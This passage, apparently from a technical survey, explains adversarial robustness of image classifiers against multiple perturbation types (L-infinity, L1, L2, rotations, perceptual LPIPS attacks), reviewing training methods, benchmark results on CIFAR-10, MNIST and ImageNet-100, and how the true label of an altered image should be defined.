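Rotations and shifts form a very different set. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel replaces each value with its neighbour's. A person barely notices, but a value may change by 200 levels where a dark outline meets a bright sky, so the shifted image usually lies far outside all three balls. The set is still small, because the attacker chooses only an angle and two distances. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, and their test attack tried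 all the combinations.

### When resisting one attack rules out resisting another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. In their example, two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and d weak features, each normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With d = 3,071 and α = 2, the mean of each weak feature is only 0.036 from zero, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features still gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

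An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 2η, or 0.072 here, can make all the weak features look like those of the other class, but that limit is far too small to flip the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature but can hardly change the sum of the weak features, which averages 111.

Now take an input of class +1 after the L-infinity attack. Its strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. An input of class −1 after the L1 attack looks exactly the same, because the attacker has flipped its strong feature and left the weak ones alone. Whatever answer a classifier gives to such inputs, it is right about one class and wrong about the other. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so

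$$\text{accuracy under L-infinity} + \text{accuracy under L1} \le 1.$$

A classifier that always predicts +1 does just as well on average. Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for L-infinity noise and small shifts, where the shifts can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

The proof shows that a conflict between perturbation types can exist in the data itself, where no training method could remove it. Real images are much more complicated than the data in the proof, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, so experiments are needed to measure the conflict in photographs.

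### Average loss and worst loss

Given attacks for n perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ, Tramèr and Boneh trained models in two ways, replacing the inner maximum of adversarial training with either

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Suppose three attacks raise the loss on an image to 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Average-loss training uses all three altered images, whose mean loss is 0.83. Worst-loss training uses only the one with a loss of 2.0, to model an attacker who picks the most damaging type of attack for each image. Union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every type of attack, measures robustness to this attacker. Both methods run every attack on every training image, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

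Tramèr and Boneh tested a wide residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and an L1 limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8.

| Training | Natural accuracy | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Average loss | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
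| Worst loss | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The worst-loss model is 5.3 points less accurate against L-infinity attacks than the model trained only on those, and 3.7 points less accurate against L1 attacks than the L1 model. Its natural accuracy is within a point of both models. In this experiment, covering a second norm mostly reduced robustness to each norm separately. If training for the two norms had not conflicted, union accuracy could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the two single-norm scores.

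Rotations and shifts gave a similar result. Union accuracy against noise and rotations was 8.7% for the model trained only on L-infinity noise and 0.0% for the model trained only on rotations. A model trained on both with the worst-loss method reached 65.7%, compared with a ceiling of 71.0%.

However, an attacker can combine perturbation types on one image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that use part of each type's limit, such as a rotation of up to 15 degrees followed by noise at half the usual limit. Combining rotation with noise lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L-infinity and L1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that mixing two norm-bounded attacks gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, because the effect of the mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects.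 Training on several perturbation types doesn't guarantee that the model will resist combinations of them, especially when one type moves the image.

### One attack for all three norms

Average-loss and worst-loss training both run a separate PGD attack inside each ball. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the norms within a single attack, called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes three possible moves from the current altered image:

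- for L-infinity, an equal change to every value, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient;
- for L2, a change proportional to the gradient;
- for L1, a change to between 5 and 20 of the values with the largest gradients.

The attack projects each result onto the corresponding ball, keeps the one with the highest loss, and starts the next step from there. It can therefore begin with an L1 step and continue with an L-infinity step, but the final image always lies in one of the three balls.

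Maini and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with limits of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. They tested it on 1,000 images with a wide range of attacks, including some that use no gradients, and restarted most attacks ten times.

| Training | Natural accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
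| L2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst loss | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average loss | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Robustness carries over between some norms much better than others. The L-infinity model comes within about four points of the L2 model on L2 attacks, even though the L-infinity cube doesn't contain the L2 ball, but it is very weak against L1 attacks. The L2 model does better than the L-infinity model on unaltered images and on the union. The L1 model's poor robustness probably reflects a failure of the training attack more than the shape of the L1 ball. The model scored 69.1% under L1 PGD, the kind of attack used in training, but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack, which needs no gradients. L1 attacks are hard to run well because the steepest step in that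 norm changes just one value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh had to design a version that changes many values per step, and their L1 model kept 66.2% accuracy at a smaller limit.

MSD has the highest union accuracy, 6.4 points above average-loss training. Compared with the L-infinity model, its natural accuracy is 2.2 points lower and its accuracy against L-infinity attacks is 2.7 points lower, but its union accuracy is 31.4 points higher. Its union accuracy is only one point below its L-infinity accuracy, so on nearly every image where it resists L-infinity attacks, it also resists attacks in the other two norms.

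It is less clear whether average or worst loss is better. Average loss is ahead by 5.7 points in the table, but Maini and colleagues found worst loss ahead on MNIST, with 42.1% against 34.9%. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, worst loss always had the higher union accuracy, though never by more than 2.5 points. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Maini and colleagues had to shrink the L2 limit used in training to 0.3 to get good results from either method on CIFAR-10, and they had to stop worst-loss training on MNIST after four passes through the data. On MNIST, only about 10% of the worst-loss settings they tried gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD settings gave more than 50%. In their results, average-loss training kept slightly more natural accuracy on both datasets, with 84.6% against 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% against 98.6% on MNIST.

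### Why MNIST is harder than it looks

On MNIST, it is much harder to train a model to resist three norms at once than to resist any one of them. With limits of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, Tramèr and Boneh's single-norm models scored 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% against attacks in the norm they were trained on. Their best model for all three norms had a natural accuracy of 97.2%, but its union accuracy, the share of inputs it classified correctly under all three attacks, was 52.4%, almost twenty points below the lowest single-norm score.

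They traced part of the problem to the network's first layer. Most MNIST pixels are black, and a network trained on L-infinity attacks learns filters that output zero until a pixel value exceeds 0.3. No attack within the L-infinity limit can brighten a black pixel past that threshold. An L2 attack can, but the filters' gradient is zero below the threshold, which gives PGD no information about which pixels to brighten. The L-infinity model was 78.1% accurate under L2 PGD but 14.0% accurate under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions.

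Models trained on all three norms learned the same filters. These lower the training loss by making the model robust to L-infinity attacks, but by making PGD fail for L1 and L2 attacks. Maini and colleagues found fewer such filters in their MSD model, which had a union accuracy of 58.4% and a natural accuracy of 98.3%. A wider perturbation set thus gives the model more ways to defeat the training attack without becoming robust, and only tests with other kinds of attack can detect this.

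### Measuring distance with a neural network

A designer can also replace the list of norms with a single distance meant to follow human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network.

Each layer of an image network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at every position, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to an L2 length of one and divides it by the square root of the number of positions, so that layers with large grids don't dominate. It then joins the results from all the layers into one long list, φ(x). The distance is

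$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2,$$

and the perturbation set contains every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The original LPIPS also weights the channels using a collection of human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out.

The study tested whether LPIPS distance matches human perception. Participants saw an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then either the same image or an attacked version, and said whether the two images were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image network, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it supports using LPIPS to set comparable limits for different attacks, but it doesn't show that LPIPS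 is accurate for any particular image.

The LPIPS set has no simple shape, which makes projection difficult. Laidlaw and colleagues' main attack instead maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big),$$

where 𝓛 is the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, and λ sets the penalty for going beyond the limit. For training they used a faster version that sometimes leaves the set. They called the method perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, and computed LPIPS either with the network under training or with a fixed AlexNet.

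The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a 50-layer residual network, with limits of 8/255 in L-infinity and 1 in L2. The warping attack shifts small regions of the image by different amounts, and the recolouring attack applies one change of colours to the whole image.

| Training | Natural accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
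| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
| All four, worst loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

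Robustness transfers unevenly between types of perturbation. Training on L-infinity noise raises accuracy against recolouring from 0.4% to 54.5%, but training on recolouring or warping gives little or no protection against noise. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes the same pattern across 21 attacks. When an L-infinity model was trained further, a few passes on a norm-bounded attack helped against most semantic attacks (changes to properties such as colour), while training on most semantic attacks made the model less robust to norm-bounded ones.

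PAT used none of the four attacks in training, yet both versions were more accurate against recolouring than the model trained on it, and the AlexNet version was more accurate against warping than the model trained on that. This is good evidence that robustness can extend to attacks not used in training. On the union of attacks, PAT with its own network scores only half a point above worst-loss training and has 1.6 points less natural accuracy, but it took about a quarter of the training time. Compared with PAT using its own network, the AlexNet version scores six points higher on the union but has nearly eleven points less natural accuracy. Both versions are about 19 or 20 points less accurate against L-infinity attacks than the model trained on those alone.

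The case for PAT is stronger on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. PAT with its own network had a union accuracy of 32.5% against five types of attack and a natural accuracy of 72.6%. The best model trained on a single attack type, L2, had 12.3% and 75.3%. But Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test average-loss or worst-loss training on ImageNet-100 because of the compute required, so the comparison leaves out the closest alternatives to PAT.

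Neither CIFAR-10 PAT model is robust within the LPIPS set itself; the two scored 2.1% and 9.8% under the full perceptual attack at a limit of 0.5. LPIPS also inherits the weaknesses of the network that computes it, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that adversarial perturbations can fool LPIPS as they fool classifiers. Better distances may help, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that a distance that fully matched human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

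Researchers still disagree about how far PAT's robustness extends. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) lists PAT among methods that work only against the attacks used in training. It reports better results on unseen norms from purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. In the paper's tests, adversarial training did better against different attacks inside one norm ball. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) updates a trained model as new kinds of attack appear, instead of trying to cover them all in advance.

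### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most published robustness figures still refer to one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points lower than accuracy against L-infinity alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to models trained on L-infinity.

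The strongest recent union results come from methods built for several norms. *RAMP* (2024) trains a network to give similar class scores under attacks in different norms, and *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations among the network's parameters. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a network with four versions of its most sensitive layers. One version specializes in unaltered images and the others in one norm each, and a small added network, the router, picks a version for each image. The table gives union accuracy under AutoAttack in all three norms.

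| Method | Dataset | L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits | Natural accuracy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1 | 59.9 |
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9 | 37.5 |
| Zhang and Wang | CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 58.34 | 18.23 |
| Zhang and Wang | ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2.0, 75 | 73.58 | 39.65 |

At the smaller limits, L1 attacks alone reduce accuracy to 59.9%, the same as the union accuracy. The L-infinity attack adds nothing to the union because the farthest corner of the L-infinity cube at 2/255 has an L2 length of only 0.43, so the whole cube lies inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. At the larger limits, the L2 attack causes almost all the failures and alone reduces accuracy to 37.6%. The choice of limits matters far more here than the new penalty, which raised union accuracy by 0.8 points at the smaller limits and 0.4 at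 the larger ones. Natural accuracy also varies a good deal between methods. One rival in Jin and colleagues' comparison had a natural accuracy of 83.5% at the larger limits but a union accuracy of 25.5%.

Zhang and Wang's union accuracy figures are probably too high, because an attacker can target the router. They tested an L-infinity attack that both steers each image to the version trained for L1 and fools that version. Accuracy fell to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100, below the union accuracy they report for each dataset. If the attack kept to the same L-infinity limits, as it appears to, true union accuracy can't be higher than these results. On CIFAR-100, that would put it below the 15.86% that Zhang and Wang report for an older method under AutoAttack. On ImageNet-100, letting the versions specialize more raised accuracy under the ordinary L-infinity attack from 41.96%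 to 47.53%, but lowered it to 15.67% under the steering attack.

Papers define "union" accuracy differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term for the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy, which is always at least as high as the share of images the model classifies correctly under both attacks.

Training for robustness to several norms also takes less computation than it used to. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that a model trained on one norm needs only three more passes through CIFAR-10 to reach competitive robustness to all three norms. Models trained on L-infinity are the best starting point. Fine-tuning ordinary models gives much lower accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images.

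### The price of a wider set

Whether a wider set improves overall accuracy depends on how many images attackers alter and how freely they can choose the alteration. Suppose again that attackers alter a share q of all images, but now always use the most damaging of the three norms. With the CIFAR-10 figures of Maini and colleagues, MSD gives higher overall accuracy than L-infinity training once q exceeds about 6.5%. Because the L2 model has a natural accuracy of 90.2%, it has the highest overall accuracy of the models in that table for q up to about 30%. Average-loss training is best from there to about 35%, and MSD is best above that. If every attack instead stays within the L-infinity limit, the L-infinity model is more accurate than MSD at any value of q, and the wider set only lowers accuracy.

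PAT protects against attacks that the designer didn't specify, but it loses more accuracy elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the version that uses its own network averages 45.6% accuracy against attack types it didn't train on, compared with 19.6% for the L-infinity model. However, its accuracy is 4.4 points lower on natural images and 18.8 points lower against L-infinity attacks. Widening the set also makes the designer responsible for the labels of more images, because training gives every image in the set the original label.

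## What it means for a perturbation to change the true label

Whether the original label is still correct for an altered image depends on the standard used to decide what the image shows. Researchers have used four: the original label, human judgement, the Bayes classifier and the current model. The same perturbation can count as fooling the model under one standard and as changing the true class under another.

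### Four standards for the label of an altered image

The simplest standard is to give every altered version of an image the original label, whatever it now shows. The min-max objective and nearly all published figures for robust accuracy use this standard. As *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) points out, scoring a model this way requires only the original label and the model's predictions, so nobody has to look at the altered images.

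The drawback is that a perfect classifier can score badly if two images from different classes lie less than ε apart. A classifier that labels both correctly gives different answers within ε of each image, so it counts as not robust on either. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the attacker can turn any input into any other. The classifier with the lowest robust error then gives every input the same label.

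A human oracle, in practice a group of people who judge an image's true label, avoids this problem. The tester compares the model's prediction on an altered image with their label for that image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, recommend comparing the prediction with the altered input's own true label, because only this guarantees that a successful attack has caused a misclassification. Using the label carried over from the original image gives the same result if small changes never alter the true label, a condition they call "truth proximity". But human judgements are slow and expensive. Two hundred passes of adversarial training through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produce ten million altered images, even counting only the final image from each attack.

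The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class for each image under the true data distribution. If two classes are equally common and have probability densities p₁ and p₂, it picks class 1 wherever p₁(x) > p₂(x). No classifier has higher natural accuracy. The Bayes classifier's choice depends on how often images like x come from each class, so it may differ from the class a person would assign to x.

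Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real photographs, and it is not uniquely defined for images that the data distribution never produces, which attacks often create. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples only if the data leave gaps in the space of possible inputs. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) assign each point in a gap the class of the nearest region that the data occupy.

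During training, the current model's prediction can also stand in for the true label, since it is immediately available for any image. Defining the label this way would be circular, because the label would change exactly when the prediction did and the model could never be wrong. The prediction makes more sense as a rough guide to where the Bayes boundary lies, which is how Kim and Wang's sensible adversary uses it.

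These standards can disagree about an ambiguous image, such as a handwritten 4 whose top an attacker has nearly closed, so that it could also be a 9. Suppose six out of ten people call it a 9, 55% of such images in the data distribution are 9s, and the current model gives the class 4 a probability of 0.6.

| Standard | Label of the altered image |
|---|---|
| Original label carried over | 4 |
| Human oracle, by majority | 9 |
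| Human oracle, with 70% agreement required | none |
| Bayes classifier | 9 |
| Current model | 4 |

Only the oracle can leave the image without a label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues) includes a "garbage class" for images that people can't assign to any class, and its experiments count a label as changed only if at least 70% of people agree on a new one. The Bayes classifier always assigns the most probable class, whether its probability is 55% or 99%. That class also depends on how common each class is, so if fours were twice as common in the data and nothing else changed, the same picture would be labeled a 4. The current model's label may change after the next batch of training.

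### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

A classifier can go wrong on an altered image in two opposite ways. In a sensitivity error, the prediction changes although the true label does not. In an invariance error, the true label changes although the prediction does not. For a classifier f, an oracle O and an image x that f labels correctly, the conditions on an altered image x′ are

$$\text{sensitivity error:}\quad f(x')\ne f(x),\;\; O(x')=O(x)$$

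$$\text{invariance error:}\quad f(x')=f(x),\;\; O(x')\ne O(x),\;\; O(x')\ne\text{garbage}.$$

Replacing O with the Bayes classifier defines the same two errors relative to that classifier. Evaluating a perturbed input against its original label detects only changes in the prediction. This evaluation counts an invariance error as a success, because the prediction still matches the original label, and counts a model as fooled when it correctly changes its prediction to match the new class.

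Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity errors and invariance errors with a classifier that assigns every image the same label. No attack can change its prediction, so it makes no sensitivity errors, but it makes an invariance error whenever an alteration changes the true class of an image it had labelled correctly.

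They also show that a nearly perfect classifier can make both kinds of error. The task is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, which hardly matters for ordinary points. An attacker can cause a sensitivity error by moving a point around the outer sphere, putting more of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier labels it as an inner point. To cause an invariance error, the attacker enlarges only the ignored coordinates of an inner point until it reaches the outer sphere, which moves a typical point by about 0.7. The classifier's measurement stays the same, so it still places the point on the inner sphere. Attacks that look for sensitivity errors fail on the inner sphere, so a test that used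 only those would miss the invariance errors.

Invariance errors need not lower natural accuracy. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues constructed data in which the true class is the sign of one feature, which is either +0.5 or −0.5. Another feature, either +1 or −1, happens to match the class nearly every time in the training and test data. A classifier that uses only the larger feature has high natural accuracy, and no L-infinity attack with a limit of 0.99 can change its predictions. But changing the smaller feature by more than 0.5 can reverse the true class without changing the prediction, so the attacker can create an invariance error on every input the classifier gets right. The classifier's robust accuracy is almost perfect under the carried-over label, but its accuracy under the true label can fall to zero. This can also happen on real data if the dataset has few images that lie between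 its classes but that people would still label.

Most attacks use small changes to alter the prediction. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers large changes that leave the prediction unchanged, and calls it an open question whether models robust to small perturbations are also robust to these.

### Adversarial risk without label changes

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, built the exclusion of label changes into the definition of adversarial risk. Their definition needs a base classifier g, which supplies the true label of every image, original or altered. In vision tasks g would be a person. A perturbation δ is adversarial for a classifier f only if it is within the limit, f agrees with g on the original image, g gives the altered image the same label as the original, and f does not. The adversarial risk is

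$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;\; g(x+\delta)=g(x)}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),g(x)\big)-\ell\big(f(x),g(x)\big)\Big],$$

where ℓ is 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they match. Subtracting the second term keeps ordinary mistakes out of the total. The result is the share of images on which the attacker can cause a sensitivity error. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also excludes label changes, but counts an image that the classifier already gets wrong as adversarial with no perturbation at all.

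Suggala and colleagues then considered training that minimizes the natural error plus λ times this risk. They proved that if g is a Bayes classifier and training can choose any function, the best solution is also a Bayes classifier, whatever λ is. So under this definition, robustness doesn't require giving up natural accuracy.

Suggala and colleagues' result for the carried-over label is weaker because it needs a margin condition, which requires that the Bayes label almost never changes within ε of an image. If some Bayes classifier meets the condition, adversarial training with carried-over labels can still reach the highest possible natural accuracy. If none does, the best solution for every λ above some value is no longer a Bayes classifier, and natural accuracy falls.

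They tested this on points drawn from two squares with sides of length 2 and a gap of 2 between them. In one square 70% of the points belong to the first class, and in the other 30% do, so no classifier can have an error below 30%. A boundary down the middle of the gap is at least 1 away from every point. Linear classifiers trained with carried-over labels kept the minimum error of 30% for every L-infinity limit up to 1. Above 1, the error could rise if λ was large.

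In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved a limit on how much carried-over labels can distort the classifier in two-class problems when the margin condition fails. They measure the distortion by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one set lies from the other. The distance between the best robust classifier and the Bayes classifier grows at most in proportion to ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough, and to the square root of ε otherwise. A small ε therefore can't move the boundary far, but it can still affect many images if they lie close together. Chowdhury and Urner give an example in which an ε only slightly too large makes the best robust classifier disagree with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs. The two results are compatible because the limit may be small for one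 distribution and large for another.

The definition used by Suggala and colleagues has two weaknesses. First, it ignores invariance errors, so a classifier that gives every image the same label has zero adversarial risk, and only the natural error in the training objective penalizes it. Second, someone has to supply g. Suggala and colleagues argue that because people usually provide the labels, a person is the Bayes classifier for the task. That is plausible for clear photographs, but a person and the Bayes classifier can disagree on altered ones. If they do, training has to compromise between the two, and λ sets the weight of each. As a practical substitute for g, Suggala and colleagues suggest a "teacher" network trained on a lot of related data. A fixed teacher avoids the circularity of using the current model, but any adversarial examples that fool the teacher are then treated as genuine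 changes of label.

### When a tiny change alters the Bayes label

Comparing the Bayes classifier with human judgement requires images whose true distribution is known. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, made such images by fitting a statistical model to each of two classes of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drawing new images from the two models. Each model is a mixture of many normal distributions, each varying mainly along a few directions, with a little noise in the others. Since the formulas for both densities are known, a program can compute the Bayes label of any image. Richardson and Weiss produced 12 datasets of faces and three of digits, and the Bayes classifier was almost 100% accurate on all of them.

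Whether small changes alter the Bayes label depends on how the two classes vary. If both are normal distributions with the same small spread in every direction, the boundary lies halfway between their centres, so an attacker has to move an image about half the distance between them. Richardson and Weiss proved that this holds in any number of dimensions. But if in some direction one class hardly varies and the other varies a lot, almost every image of the first class lies very close to the boundary.

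A single direction is enough to see why. Suppose that both classes are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. A value of 0 is a hundred times as likely under class 1. The two densities are equal where

$$\frac{t^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.01^2}-\frac{1}{1^2}\right)=\ln 100,$$

which gives t ≈ 0.03. A shift of 0.03 is three standard deviations for class 1 but nothing unusual for class 2, so any larger shift changes the Bayes label.

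The faces showed the same effect. In one version of each dataset, Richardson and Weiss gave every component the same low noise. Changing a face's Bayes label from male to female or back then took an average L2 change of 3.3, and the altered faces looked clearly different. In another version, they added a component with much more noise to each class, and the average fell to 0.9. Changes below 1.5 are almost impossible to see in these images, so a person would not notice a change of average size even though it changed the Bayes label.

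This is a reason not to treat the Bayes classifier as a substitute for human judgement. However, the noisy components were artificial, and nobody has established whether real photographs have asymmetries this strong.

In the low-noise datasets, small perturbations change neither the Bayes label nor what a person sees, yet convolutional networks (the usual kind of image network) were still easy to fool. On smiling faces, a network's prediction changed after an average L2 perturbation of 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the Bayes classifier. Training on up to a million images made no significant difference. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, an older method that compares each image with stored examples, was trained on the same data, and its prediction changed after an average perturbation of 2.23. The networks' errors are sensitivity errors by either standard, and they come from the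 way the networks learn. Training with TRADES made the networks robust at only one of the settings that Richardson and Weiss tried, and their natural accuracy at that setting was well below that of the Bayes classifier.

The support vector machine was also harder to fool on pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes, but its natural accuracy averaged 7% lower than the networks'. So the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier of real photographs can be both as accurate as a network and much more robust.

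Even a known data distribution may not determine a single Bayes classifier. If all the data lie on a thin surface in the space of possible images, any two classifiers that agree on the surface have the same natural accuracy, however much they differ just off it. Suggala and colleagues proved that, for one such distribution, ordinary training by gradient descent is very likely to find a classifier that has no natural error but that an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs. Natural accuracy doesn't distinguish that classifier from a robust one, which is a reason to use adversarial training even when no perturbation changes the true label.

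### The smallest label-changing distance

A designer who wants to keep label changes out of training needs to know how far each image is from the nearest image of another class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues define this distance for an image x with label y as

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\text{garbage}\}\}.$$

Changes that only make the image unreadable don't count as changing its true label. The distance ε* depends on the norm and on the standard used to decide the true label, so one image has several values.

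A single ε can't suit every image if ε* varies between them. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points in a plane. Two points from different classes are 0.2 apart on the left, and another such pair is 1.1 apart on the right. The Bayes boundary is halfway between the points in each pair, so ε* is 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. A limit of 0.3 is too large on the left, where it forces the classifier to give one label to points from both sides of the boundary. It is too small on the right, where the classifier may still make sensitivity errors on changes between 0.3 and 0.55. A limit of 0.1 removes the conflict on the left but lets the boundary on the right come as close as 0.1 to one of the points, when it could be 0.55 from both.

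Chowdhury and Urner therefore propose a separate limit for each image, as large as possible without changing the label the Bayes classifier assigns. Since the Bayes classifier is unknown, they estimate the limit from the distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. If each limit is at most half that distance, the perturbation sets of images with different labels don't overlap. But the true label may still change within a set, because the nearest image of another class may not be in the training data.

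A single ε can be both too small and too large for the same image, because L2 distance doesn't match what people consider a change of subject. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues show that replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can take an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. A model trained to resist every change of that size has to label the pineapple a goldfinch, but one trained at a smaller limit may still make sensitivity errors on the noisy image.

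It would be hard to solve this with a better distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They proved that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, one could store a single labelled example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example, which would always be correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance. Two images are 0 apart if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 apart if it doesn't.

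The lemma implies that anyone with an aligned distance would not need adversarial training. But alignment is very strict, since it requires a thin, slanted 4 to be closer to every other 4 than to any 9. To avoid label changes in training, a designer only needs a set around each training image that contains no other class, and a distance that isn't aligned may provide one. Some changes that preserve the label would still fall outside the set, and the model could remain sensitive to them.

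### One attack judged by different standards

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple data distribution for which natural accuracy and robust accuracy must conflict. Like Tramèr and Boneh's example with two norms, it has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, one strong feature x₁, and d weak features with mean ηy and variance 1. The figures below assume that d = 100, η = 0.3, and the strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.

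A classifier can average the weak features and predict the sign of the result. For class +1, the average has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1, so it is positive unless it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. The natural accuracy is therefore Φ(3), or 99.87%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a natural accuracy of 95%.

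An L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by ε towards the wrong class, which reduces the mean of the average to 0.3 − ε. The averaging classifier's accuracy under the carried-over label is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3-\varepsilon}{0.1}\right)=\Phi(3-10\varepsilon).$$

The strong feature still gives 95% accuracy, because reversing its sign takes a change of at least 1. The two accuracies are equal when 3 − 10ε = 1.645, or ε ≈ 0.136. Above that limit, the strong feature is the better choice under attack.

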